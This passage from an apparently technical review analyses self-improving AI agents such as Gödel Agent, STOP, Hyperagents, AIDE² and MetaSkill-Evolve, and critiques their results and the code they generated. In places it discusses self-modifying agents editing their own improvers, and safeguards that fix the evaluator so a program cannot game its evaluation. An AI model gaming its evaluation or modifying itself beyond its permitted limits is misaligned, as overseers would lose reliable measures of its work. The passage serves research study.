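Gödel Agent has the highest score in every row, but its lead over Meta Agent Search is wide only on MGSM, at 10.8 points. On DROP the lead is 1.5 points, and the two intervals just touch. The leads of 1.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on GPQA are well inside the intervals, so the experiment does not show that either system is better on those benchmarks.

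The GPQA intervals are probably also too narrow. They are about ±3.3 points, which is what 830 independent answers would give. But the 830 answers came from five evaluations of the same 166 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to different questions would. The small validation set may also have limited the agent's progress. With 32 questions, each is worth about three points, which makes it hard to recognise an edit that raises accuracy by two.

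The intervals reflect uncertainty about the test questions and leave out variation between runs of self-improvement. Yin and colleagues do not explain how they derive the single figure in the table from six runs. If it comes from the best run, a user who runs the agent once should expect a lower result.

### Where the gain on MGSM came from

Yin and colleagues took the figures for all the other systems from Hu and colleagues instead of rerunning them. They followed the same set-up, and the copied figures match the gains over the best hand-designed agents that Hu and colleagues report for Meta Agent Search, which are 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM. But the two teams may have sampled different questions or used different code to read the model's answers, and either difference could shift a score by a few points.

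The best MGSM policy in the appendix is very simple. It asks GPT-3.5 for five replies, instructs it to explain step by step, give a whole number and verify each step, and returns the most common answer. Self-consistency, one of the hand-designed baselines, has nearly the same structure. It also collects several chains of thought and returns the most common answer, but it scored 28.2%, while Gödel Agent's policy scored 64.2%.

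Differences between the teams' testing code could explain some of this gap, but another result from Yin and colleagues suggests that they do not explain most of it. To check for luck, the researchers ran 30 independent rounds of random sampling with the starting policy's prompts. Accuracy stayed around 30%, close to the 28.0% they had copied for chain of thought. The prompt's wording is a likelier cause. The policy that scored 45% in the model's analysis still made only one call per question, but it required a whole number. Many of the starting policy's answers may have failed because they were in the wrong form.

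If so, the agent found an easy and valuable repair, which is a success for a system that had only test feedback. But a fixed improver can also rewrite a prompt, so the repair would not be evidence that self-reference helped. The random-sampling check can't show whether self-reference helped, because it involves no feedback or edits. A better control would run Gödel Agent with its improver fixed, so that the model could edit only the policy. The paper does not include such a run.

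### Cost

According to the appendix, a complete run of 30 iterations cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to faster convergence, because their agent can change direction in response to feedback. Most of the $15 is spent on the growing history, which makes each prompt longer than the last. They suggest that a way of forgetting old material would reduce this cost.

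This comparison is slightly too favorable to Gödel Agent if the benchmark scores depended on having six runs to choose from. Six runs at $15 each cost $90, still less than a third of $300. The appendix does not break down the $300, so readers can't tell how much was spent on writing agents and how much on testing them.

### Which parts of the agent matter

Yin and colleagues gave the agent four aids beyond its basic actions: a chance to reason before acting, the error handler, the ability to run code, and a ready-made function for calling a language model. They then removed the aids one at a time and measured accuracy on MGSM.

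| Version | MGSM accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 64.2% | |
| Without reasoning before acting | 50.8% | −13.4 |
| Without error handling | 49.4% | −14.8 |
| Without running code | 57.1% | −7.1 |
| Without the function for calling a model | 60.4% | −3.8 |

Error handling matters because language models often make coding mistakes, and without it a single mistake can end the run. The researchers say the last two aids have minimal impact because the agent can write equivalents for itself. But a loss of 7.1 points seems more than minimal when the interval around the full score is ±3.4, although the paper does not report how many runs each figure is based on.

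If either of the two most important aids is removed, the agent scores below Meta Agent Search, which has its own repair loop with up to five attempts. Gödel Agent's lead on this benchmark therefore depends on parts that people designed. Yin and colleagues present the system as a way to escape the limits of human design, but they say they added these parts because current models are limited.

The results without reasoning suggest that analysing a failure before editing helps the model, but they do not show that its edits address the failures it analysed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) raises this problem for Gödel Agent, STOP and several related systems. The published results for these systems cover gains at the end of a run and the effects of removing components, and neither shows whether a particular edit addressed the error that prompted it. A model that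 made sensible but generic changes, such as adding a vote over five answers, could produce the same results.

### A hundred runs on MGSM

Yin and colleagues ran the agent 100 times on MGSM, again starting from chain of thought, to find out how often the process goes wrong. The agent terminated unexpectedly in 4% of the runs. Its performance dropped at some point in 92% of them, and in 14% it finished with a lower score than it started with.

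Much of the 92% could be noise. GPT-3.5's replies vary, so if the agent tested one unchanged policy twice, the second score would be lower almost half the time. Over a run with many tests, at least one drop is nearly certain even if no edit does harm. The paper does not specify how large a drop had to be to count.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the 14% of runs that ended below their starting score. The starting policy scores around 30% and a successful run roughly doubles that, so these runs usually missed a large gain that other runs found. With 100 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. If it is 14%, six runs would include at least one failure about 60% of the time.

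These failures also indicate that the agent does not reliably undo changes that lower its score. If it always did, a run could end below its starting score only through noise in the tests. A programmer could prevent most of these failures by keeping a copy of the starting policy where the agent cannot modify it, testing it against the final policy on the same validation questions, and returning the better one. *Polaris*, a later Gödel agent for small language models, makes minimal patches to the policy and checks them conservatively.

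### When the improver breaks itself

Yin and colleagues report that the unexpected terminations typically happened after the agent modified its improver. A broken policy is relatively harmless because the improver can still read the error message and prompt the model for a repair. If the improver breaks, the agent may have no working code left that can call the model.

For example, suppose the model renames the variable that holds the latest score but misses one place where the main function uses it to build a prompt. The next call to the main function will fail while building the prompt, before the agent takes any action, so an error handler that covers only those actions will not catch it. A new main function could also leave out the call to itself, in which case the run would end without an error.

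The 4% would not include less obvious damage. If an edit stopped the improver from passing error messages to the model, the run would continue, but the model would have to guess what had gone wrong. Later edits would probably be worse, and the researchers would see only a lower final score. STOP tests each new improver before adopting it, so a working candidate can beat a broken one. Gödel Agent runs no such test before an update takes effect.

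### How often did the agent edit its improver?

Self-reference can only help if the agent rewrites its improver, and Yin and colleagues did not report how often it did. They counted each kind of action the agent took, but grouped updates to the policy with updates to the improver. All nine code listings in the appendices are versions of `solver`, the policy, so none shows a rewritten improver. They include the best policies for the four benchmarks and three stages of a single run on MGSM.

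The agent certainly edited its improver. The terminations are evidence of a few edits, and in a case study on an arithmetic game, Yin and colleagues mention better error reports, parallel processing, improved logs and the removal of redundant code. The paper does not measure whether the agent found better policies after making these changes.

The model probably edited mostly the policy. The score measures only the policy, so making the improver better or worse doesn't immediately change the score. The goal prompt also includes instructions to study questions that the policy got wrong and to avoid unnecessary code changes. Unlike STOP, which has to produce a new improver in every round, Gödel Agent can leave its improver unchanged for all 30 iterations.

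Yin and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could record which function each update replaces. They could also take the improver from the end of a run, give it the original chain-of-thought policy and a fresh history, and compare its progress with the original improver's over the same number of iterations.

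## Later systems that search over their own improvement code

In Promptbreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), the improver is a piece of English text. The program starts with a population whose members each combine task prompts, which instruct a language model how to approach a set of questions, with a mutation prompt, which instructs it how to rewrite a task prompt. The program picks two members, scores both on a sample of questions, and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It occasionally has the model rewrite a mutation prompt too. A mutation prompt has no score of its own and survives only if the task prompts attached to it keep winning. People wrote the instructions for rewriting mutation prompts and the code that runs the contests, and the system never changes either.

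In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) extended the idea to a whole codebase. Their agent solves programming problems by reading files, editing them and running commands, and it can work on its own source code in the same way. The program tests each version on a benchmark and stores it with its results. The best version so far then reviews these records and edits the code to produce the next version. On a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, the score rose from 17% to 53%. Because the task agent and the meta agent are the same program and both edit code, a higher score is some evidence of a better improver. This is harder to claim for STOP's parity puzzles or Gödel Agent's maths questions.

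### Hyperagents

That evidence is available only when the task is programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at modifying its own code. They published Hyperagents in March 2026, with a revised version dated 3 November 2026. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that keeps an archive of coding agents that edit themselves. Before each edit, the older system uses a fixed, human-written prompt to decide what the agent should improve, and Hyperagents drops that fixed step.

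A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can edit any file in the program, including its own. In outline, the search does this:

```
archive = the initial hyperagent and its score
repeat for a set number of iterations:
    parents = a random choice from the archive, weighted by score and number of children
    for each parent:
        child = a copy of the parent, edited by the parent's meta agent
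        score = the result of the child's task agent on the tasks
        if the child runs, add it and its score to the archive
```

Zhang and colleagues made the initial hyperagent simple. Its task agent sends the task to the model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left.

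A child program enters the archive if it runs, even if it scores worse than its parent. A bad edit therefore wastes one iteration, and the search can go back to any earlier program, which STOP cannot do.

The rule for choosing parents favours programs that score well and have few children. Let α be a program's score, α_mid the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n the number of its children that ran. The program's weight is

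w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds four programs, so that α_mid is 0.5:

| Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.183 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.018 | 3% |

The program with the best score has already been a parent three times, so the untried program at 0.4 is now more likely to become one. Even the worst program still has a small chance of being chosen.

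### What a hyperagent can edit

An appendix to the paper sets out the limits of self-modification:

- **Editable:** the prompts, output parsing, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow of both agents, and the number and arrangement of their model calls and retries. Each iteration has a time limit.
- **Fixed:** the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

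Zhang and colleagues held these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They also ran a preliminary experiment in which the program could change the parent rule.

Much of the improvement comes from the fixed parts. A meta agent chooses how to edit the program it belongs to, but only if the parent rule selects that program. In STOP, the code that chooses among candidates is part of the improver, so the model can rewrite it. Hyperagents lets the model edit much more code than STOP does, but uses a fixed, human-written formula for this choice.

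### Results on paper review and robotics

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two non-coding tasks at once, for 100 iterations. In paper review, the task agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Training, validation and the final test each used 100 papers. In the robotics task, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour as the robot learns by trial and error. The reward function had to make the robot walk forward during the run, but raise its torso as high as possible in the final test. Jumping works better for this than standing tall.

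The comparison systems included the original Darwin Gödel Machine and a version whose fixed prompt the researchers had rewritten by hand for these tasks. The table shows median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
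| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

Hyperagents scored significantly higher than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on paper review and robotics (p < 0.05). The customised version also significantly outperformed the original on both tasks. Hyperagents scored higher than the customised version by 0.120 on paper review and 0.024 on robotics, but neither difference was significant.

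The original was a weak baseline, and Zhang and colleagues expected it to do badly. Its fixed prompt contains a GitHub issue, the agent's attempted patch and the test results, with an instruction to plan improvements to the agent's coding ability, which is poor guidance for reviewing papers. The customised version is a more informative comparison because it shows what people can achieve by adapting the prompt themselves. Hyperagents did at least about as well without that work, which is a useful result even if they did no better.

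Five runs are too few to settle which system was better. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs. With five pairs, it can give p < 0.05 only if the same system does better in every pair. The confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the five runs and taking the median. With so few runs, a standard interval of this kind stretches from the worst run to the best. On paper review, the worst Hyperagents run therefore matched the median run of the customised system.

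The agent learned less about judging papers than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The initial agent scored zero because its replies were in the wrong format, and a program that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. The gain from 0.5 to 0.710 is more interesting, but a hand-designed reviewer from the earlier project AI-Scientist-v2 already scored 0.630 on the same test. On robotics, a default reward function that directly rewards the measured quantity scored 0.348, the same as the customised system's median. The agents from Hyperagents almost always produced jumping, while those from the customised system often got stuck at standing tall.

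The formatting problem may also have slowed progress on robotics. To save computing time, the researchers first tested each new program on ten papers and three repetitions of the robotics task. A program that failed completely on either received zero for all the remaining tests on both. A program with an excellent reward function but badly formatted reviews would lose half its robotics score. This rule favours any system that fixes the format early, regardless of its other merits.

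The original Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt that people designed for coding tasks, so it is not at a disadvantage on Polyglot, a coding benchmark. Hyperagents raised its score on 50 training tasks from 0.140 to 0.340 in 80 iterations, compared with 0.140 to 0.380 for the older system. On the full benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 and the older system from 0.142 to 0.307. Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as comparable, so an editable meta agent brought no clear advantage on coding tasks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting the meta agent change. The researchers tested that separately by freezing the meta agent.

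### AIDE²

AIDE² applies a similar search to a program that already improves code. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built the system at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Its inner loop is a research agent that takes existing code and a way to measure the code's performance, proposes and runs one edited version after another, and returns the version it selects as best. In STOP's terms, the research agent is an improver.

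The outer loop edits the research agent's code and grades the result. To grade an agent a, it runs the agent on T tasks and averages the scores of the programs that come back:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂_t), summed over the tasks t,

where x̂_t is the program that the agent returns for task t. This has the same form as STOP's meta-utility. One difference is the private score, r_priv, which uses data that the research agent never sees. While it works, the agent can see only a public score. The tasks cover machine learning, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and the design of scaffolds for other agents. The researchers run each task several times and average the results.

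Another difference is that every agent has the same dollar budget for each task, which must cover both its model calls and the cost of running its candidate programs. A rewrite that sends more prompts, as STOP's four-round improver did, has to save money elsewhere, such as by shortening each prompt.

The initial research agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of Weco's older agent AIDE. It drafts new programs, repairs broken ones, and tries to improve the one with the best score so far. The inner loop used Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well within the grading tasks' budgets as the more expensive models the researchers tested. The outer loop used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, because proposing a rewrite costs much less than grading one.

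### Which program does the editing

If the outer loop's rewrite scores higher than the best agent so far, that rewrite becomes the code to edit next. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. But AIDE_human, Weco's own commercial research agent, did the editing throughout the main run, and it was never changed or replaced by an accepted rewrite.

The main run therefore had a fixed improver, unlike STOP. The run looks more self-referential than it is because the policy is a program that improves other programs. A better policy helped find the next one only by serving as a better starting point.

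The two loops use agents of the same general design, so a discovered agent can take over the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment, but the results were inconclusive. The main run is evidence that a fixed research agent can improve another agent's code at a much larger scale than in the parity experiments, but it doesn't show whether the improved agent is better at improving agents.

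### The eight-day run

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites. The outer loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human scored 0.749 when graded the same way, so roughly the first three-fifths of the gain brought the simplified agent up to the level of Weco's product. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the run the researchers studied in detail was the most productive of the three.

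Some of the seven accepted rewrites may have been lucky. They raised the grade by a total of 0.075, an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat shortfalls of 0.004 to 0.007 among the rejected rewrites as small compared with the variation between runs. Noise of that size could also make a useless rewrite score above the current best. Because the outer loop keeps the highest grade so far, the final 0.778 probably includes some good luck. The researchers acknowledge that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for everything after it.

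The private score filtered out some changes that helped only on the data the agents could see. Across all three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so the outer loop could have accepted them if it had used that score instead.

### Held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on benchmarks not used for selection: the initial agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and AIDE_human. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains machine learning research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem unlike any in the selection tasks. The ± figures are one standard error, and higher scores are better.

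| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE_human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both discovered agents beat the initial agent on all four benchmarks by margins well above the standard errors, which is strong evidence that they are better agents and did not just score well by chance. The two rewrites accepted between steps 47 and 85 added less. AIDE₈₅ is clearly better than AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench, and the differences on the other three benchmarks are within the noise.

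AIDE₈₅ has a higher average than AIDE_human on every benchmark, but the lead is far outside the noise only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench it is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench much less than one. The lead on the weather task is large, but that benchmark is a single problem, which each agent attempted three times. Both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the weather model every time, while AIDE_human found a comparable solution at most once. With only one problem, it is hard to know whether the discovered agents are better at unfamiliar science or happened to suit this weather model.

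Most of the benchmarks cap the cost of a run in dollars, but FML-Bench caps the number of steps at 100. AIDE₈₅ uses much shorter prompts than AIDE_human, which saves money but not steps. That could be one reason its advantage nearly disappears on FML-Bench.

AIDE_human is Weco's own product, so the company built both sides of this comparison and ran the tests. Srikanth and colleagues provide some outside evidence that AIDE_human is a strong baseline. After two years of development, it scored above six other research agents in their tests on FML-Bench, although the margins among the leaders were small compared with the noise, and the tests left out the agent introduced with the benchmark. The largest and clearest win over AIDE_human came on ALE-Bench, where that agent was weak, scoring slightly below even the simplified AIDE₀.

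The researchers also tested AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with stronger models and a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 ± 22, slightly more than AIDE₀ with the much more expensive Claude Fable 5, at 1796 ± 24. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Claude Fable 5 the two agents scored within one standard error of each other. Some of the difference on ALE-Bench arose because AIDE₀ puts its whole history into each prompt. In 48 of the larger-budget runs, the prompt grew too long for the model and the run ended early.

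### MetaSkill-Evolve

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) returns to improvers written in English, as in Promptbreeder. It works with skills, which are text files of instructions that an agent loads before it starts a task. Several systems rewrite skills automatically. *SkillEvolver* (2026) revises a skill based on other agents' attempts to use it, but doesn't change the agent that does the revising. MetaSkill-Evolve revises both the skills and the instructions for revising them. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes another system that does both.

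MetaSkill-Evolve improves a skill through five calls to the same model. The first diagnoses a failure and gives it a short label. The second looks up earlier edits that dealt with similar failures, the third decides how many new versions to try, the fourth proposes an edit, and the fifth writes it to the file. Each call has its own instruction file, and the five files together form the meta-skill.

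The fast loop uses these files to improve the task skill. It runs the current skill on some training examples, takes the example with the worst score, and passes it through the five roles. It then scores each new skill on validation examples, and a new skill can become a parent only if it scores higher than its own parent.

The slow loop runs after every second pass of the fast loop and improves the meta-skill. It first calculates how productive the current meta-skill has been:

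P = average of (new skill's score − its parent's score) over the last two new skills.

If one new skill gained four points and the other lost two, P is one point. The loop combines this figure with the recent labels, diagnoses and results into a report that looks like a single failed training example. It then passes the report through the same five roles, which now edit their own instruction files. They rewrite all five files in one round so that a new set of failure labels, for example, reaches both the role that assigns the labels and the role that proposes edits.

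Unlike AIDE² in its main run, MetaSkill-Evolve lets the improver edit itself, but the order of the five roles and the timing of the slow loop stay fixed. The slow loop puts a rewritten meta-skill into use without testing it first, so if the new instructions are worse, this becomes apparent only when later edits to the task skill fail.

Productivity also affects which branch the search continues. Wang and colleagues rank each candidate by its score, plus half its P, plus 0.25 / (1 + the number of times the search has already chosen it). With scores between 0 and 1, an average gain of four points adds only 0.02 to this total, while choosing a branch for the first time lowers it by 0.125. In practice, the search therefore depends far more on the skill's own score and on how often the branch has already been chosen than on how good the branch's improver is.

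### Does the slow loop help?

Wang and colleagues tested the system with one fixed model, Gemma-4 31B, on OfficeQA (questions about office documents), SealQA (questions that require searching), and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). The normal run has five passes of the fast loop and two of the slow loop. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out tasks.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
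|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Hand-written skill, never revised | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Fast loop only | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Both loops | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |
| Both loops, one extra pass of each | 48.94 | 44.14 | 90.38 |
| Both loops, no sharing between branches | 39.84 | 41.44 | 92.31 |

Adding the slow loop appears to raise scores by 6.38 points on OfficeQA, 8.05 on SealQA and 1.92 on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues credit these gains to the evolving meta-skill. But by their own description, the version with only the fast loop also tries one new skill per pass instead of up to three, and cannot use ideas from other branches. Over five passes, the full system can choose among up to fifteen new skills instead of five, which would help even if the meta-skill never changed.

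The last two rows of the table cast further doubt on the gain. With one extra pass of each loop, the OfficeQA score falls to exactly its score without the slow loop, and the ALFWorld score falls below its score without the slow loop. With the slow loop kept but sharing between branches removed, OfficeQA scores about nine points lower than with both removed. Either the slow loop does harm under slightly different conditions, or scores vary so much between runs that a six-point gain means little. The researchers report no repeated runs that would distinguish these explanations. The ALFWorld scores are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests a test of 52 tasks, so the gain there would amount to one more task solved.

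In *Learning from Revision Consequences*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested MetaSkill-Evolve as a baseline for their own competing method. They used three benchmarks and two models, and averaged most results over three runs. MetaSkill-Evolve scored higher than *SkillEvolver*, whose improver is fixed, in four of the six cases and lower in two. The differences ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 11 points on a set of biomedical problems. Feng and colleagues conclude that MetaSkill-Evolve does not consistently do better, though they had little reason to tune a rival method carefully.

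In another, more favourable test, they froze the final meta-skill, reset the task skills, and had the system learn new ones on ALFWorld tasks it had not seen. MetaSkill-Evolve scored 49.25% with one model and 76.12% with the other, while SkillEvolver scored 42.54% and 73.13%. The old task skills were gone, so the evolved instructions for improvement may themselves have helped. But the two systems also differ in other ways, so a run of MetaSkill-Evolve with its original instructions would have been a better comparison.

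Feng and colleagues also identify a weakness in the signal that drives the slow loop. Scores may rise after a change to the meta-skill because the new instructions are better, or because the search has reached a skill that was easy to improve. Their own method runs the search twice from the same starting point, once with the old meta-skill and once with the new one. They compared this result with the original change in score for each revision they tested with one of the models. Leaving out ties, the two measures agreed on whether the revision had helped in 18 of 33 cases on ALFWorld, about the rate expected by chance, and in only 6 of 24 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The paired searches are also noisy, since each lasted only two steps in the one run that the paper traces in detail. But if the original scores reliably showed which revisions helped, the two measures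 should have agreed much more often.

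## The search strategies that the models wrote

A scaffold is ordinary code, so anyone can read a self-written improver to see how it searches. Zelikman and colleagues print about a dozen improvers that GPT-4 wrote in the STOP experiments. Many of these were only proposals, and the paper does not report how often each strategy was selected or how well it scored. Some of the printed improvers come from runs with an earlier version of the seed improver.

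### Beam search

GPT-4 proposed beam search more often than any other method. A beam search keeps several of the best solutions found so far and tries to improve each of them. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

Take the slow sorting function from earlier, which scores 0.125, with a beam width of two and three replies from the model for each program:

| Step | Scores of the new programs | Kept |
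|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the original | A: 0.40, B: 0.25, C: 0.20 | A and B |
| Rewrite A | 0.40, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rewrite B | 0.15, 0.80, 0.27 | 0.80 |

A greedy search would have kept only A and used all six later replies on it. Here B used a better algorithm with one slow step, and repairing that step gave the fastest program. However, beam search uses half its later replies on B, and those would have been wasted if B had not led to a better program.

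The simplest beam search that GPT-4 wrote has two rounds. It requests ten programs at a temperature of 0.9 and keeps three, then requests five revisions of each at a temperature of 0.4. The plan is sensible, but the second prompt leaves out the score function, so the model revises each program without information about how the search will score it. The code also returns the best program from the second round even if one from the first round was better. A more elaborate version fixes this by recording the best program so far. It also stores scores to avoid calculating them twice, and lowers the temperature after each round.

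### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions and produces new ones by combining two parents (crossover) and making small changes (mutation). GPT-4 often proposed this approach, but Zelikman and colleagues found that many of its versions could not realistically work.

One strategy mutates a program by replacing random characters with random letters. If each character has a 1% chance of changing, a program of 500 characters gets five changes on average and has a 0.7% chance of staying unchanged. Almost any such change breaks the code, for example by turning `return` into `rqturn`. The crossover step cuts two programs at a random character and joins the pieces, which usually breaks them too. The resulting programs then replace the whole population, so the search loses even the good programs that the model wrote at the start.

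A better version has the language model do the mutation. It joins the first lines of one program to the last lines of another, then asks the model to improve the result. The joined code may still be broken, but the model can repair it. This version also keeps the parents as candidates for selection, so a bad generation does no lasting harm. Its main problem is the number of model calls it needs. Ten generations of ten offspring, plus the first batch, would take 101 calls, and the limits that Zelikman and colleagues print are only five or six.

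In both versions, GPT-4 had to decide which part of the genetic algorithm the language model should carry out. According to the paper's appendix on novelty, such choices are part of the difficulty, and only a small share of the proposed genetic algorithms used the model for both crossover and mutation.

The weaker models had similar trouble turning ideas into code. GPT-3.5 proposed reasonable methods, including genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its strategies randomly replaced strings in a few lines of a program, which often left a short parity solver working but broke the longer improver. Only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%. Mixtral mostly made small, harmless changes, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation.

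### Improving one function at a time

A less common strategy splits a program into its functions and asks the model to improve each one separately. Suppose a program has five functions that need fixing, and each reply has a 50% chance of fixing any one of them. A reply that rewrites the whole program has a one in 32 chance of fixing all five, so 20 such replies have a 47% chance of including a complete fix. If the improver instead requests four versions of each function, also 20 replies in total, the chance that every function has at least one good version is 72%. The improver still has to find the right combination, which is easier if the score rises with each repair.

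GPT-4's printed program does not get this benefit, because it inserts each new function into the original program rather than into the best version so far. The final result therefore has at most one improved function. A programmer could fix this by changing only which program the code edits.

In a related approach, GPT-4 varied the prompt instead. One request might be for better data structures and the next for lower memory use, so that the replies differ more than with a single general instruction.

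### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, because the route to a much better one may pass through it. If the score changes by Δ and Δ is negative, the chance of accepting the new solution is

e^(Δ/T),

where T is called the temperature. The search starts with a high T, accepting many bad moves, and lowers it over time.

GPT-4 used one variable for both the simulated annealing temperature and the language model's temperature. Early in the search, the model's replies vary more and the program accepts more of the bad ones. Zelikman and colleagues knew of no earlier scaffold that used simulated annealing, and thought the idea clever.

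The code would probably not work well. T starts at 1.0 and falls by 40% after each round, with at most five rounds. A program that scores 0.1 lower than the current one has a 90% chance of acceptance in the first round and a 46% chance in the fifth. After each batch of replies, the code also reconsiders the original program, which can replace one that scores 0.1 higher with these same probabilities. The code takes its final program from the variable `best_solution`, which holds the last program accepted and may not be the best one found.

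### Bandits and the UCB1 formula

The multi-armed bandit problem is named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and has to decide how often to try each one. Playing only the machine with the best average so far risks missing a better one that had a few unlucky tries. UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002, gives each arm i the value

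x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ),

and plays the arm with the highest value. Here x̄ᵢ is the arm's average payout, nᵢ is the number of times the gambler has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for arms with few tries.

Suppose an improver has to choose between two temperatures for its next request. It has used 0.4 sixteen times, with an average score of 0.70, and 1.0 four times, with an average of 0.55. N is 20, so:

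- Temperature 0.4: 0.70 + √(5.99 / 16) = 0.70 + 0.61 = 1.31
- Temperature 1.0: 0.55 + √(5.99 / 4) = 0.55 + 1.22 = 1.77

The improver chooses 1.0, despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.55, the improver will use 1.0 seven times in a row before going back to 0.4. With scores between 0 and 1, the bonus outweighs the averages until the improver has tried each arm many times, so UCB1 is a poor fit for an improver that can make only six calls.

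GPT-4 wrote one bandit that chooses between temperatures in this way. As printed, it stops with an error the first time it tries to find the temperature with the highest value, because its table of temperatures starts empty.

In another version, the arms are the three best programs so far, and the improver uses UCB1 to decide which to work on next. This code runs, but it builds the prompt once, from the original program, before the search begins, so the model receives the original whichever program UCB1 selects. The code also counts each reply as a model call. With a limit of six calls and six replies per call, it stops after the first call. UCB1 therefore chooses only once, among three copies of the starting program.

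### The improver after ten rounds

Zelikman and colleagues print one improver from the end of a ten-round run. This one did win selection. In outline, it does this:

```
improve(solution, utility, model):
    prompt       = code of solution + description of utility + request for a better version
    best         = three copies of the solution, with its score
    explore_rate = 0.1
    while budget remains and progress has not stalled:
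        temperature = a value that falls as the budget runs down
        with probability explore_rate, raise the temperature for this batch
        replies     = a batch of replies to the prompt
        add any improvements to best, and keep the top three
        adjust explore_rate
    return the first program in best
```

The rule for raising the temperature is an epsilon-greedy strategy, which usually does what has worked best so far but tries something else with a small probability, epsilon. Here epsilon starts at 10%. The improver counts how many improvements came from ordinary batches and how many from high-temperature ones, and adjusts epsilon to favour whichever kind has been more productive. It stops after three batches in a row without progress.

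The improver acquired these parts gradually. The first change made the temperature depend on the number of calls used. The second added the stopping rule and let the number of replies vary between batches. The seventh round added the high-temperature batches, and the eighth added the counter that adjusts epsilon. Zelikman and colleagues say later rounds generally brought smaller and less creative changes, such as storing scores or adding to a list of hints. They present this run as a partial exception.

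The epsilon-greedy rule has few chances to explore. If the improver sends six batches and epsilon stays at 10%, it has a 53% chance of never sending a high-temperature batch. Like the bandit over programs, this improver subtracts replies from calls and builds its prompt before the loop, so the list of three programs seems to affect which replies count as improvements but not what the model reads.

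If so, the improver works much like the seed, with one clear advantage. Its list starts with the original program, so it can return that program if every reply is worse. The paper doesn't give this improver's own score, so it's hard to know how much the rest of the code helped.

The selected improver, which was also used in the transfer experiment, contains code that does nothing useful. It sends its three batches at fixed temperatures, then uses the scores to calculate new temperatures that it never applies. STOP scores an improver as a whole, so useless code can remain as long as it does no obvious harm.

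### Gödel Agent and the Game of 24

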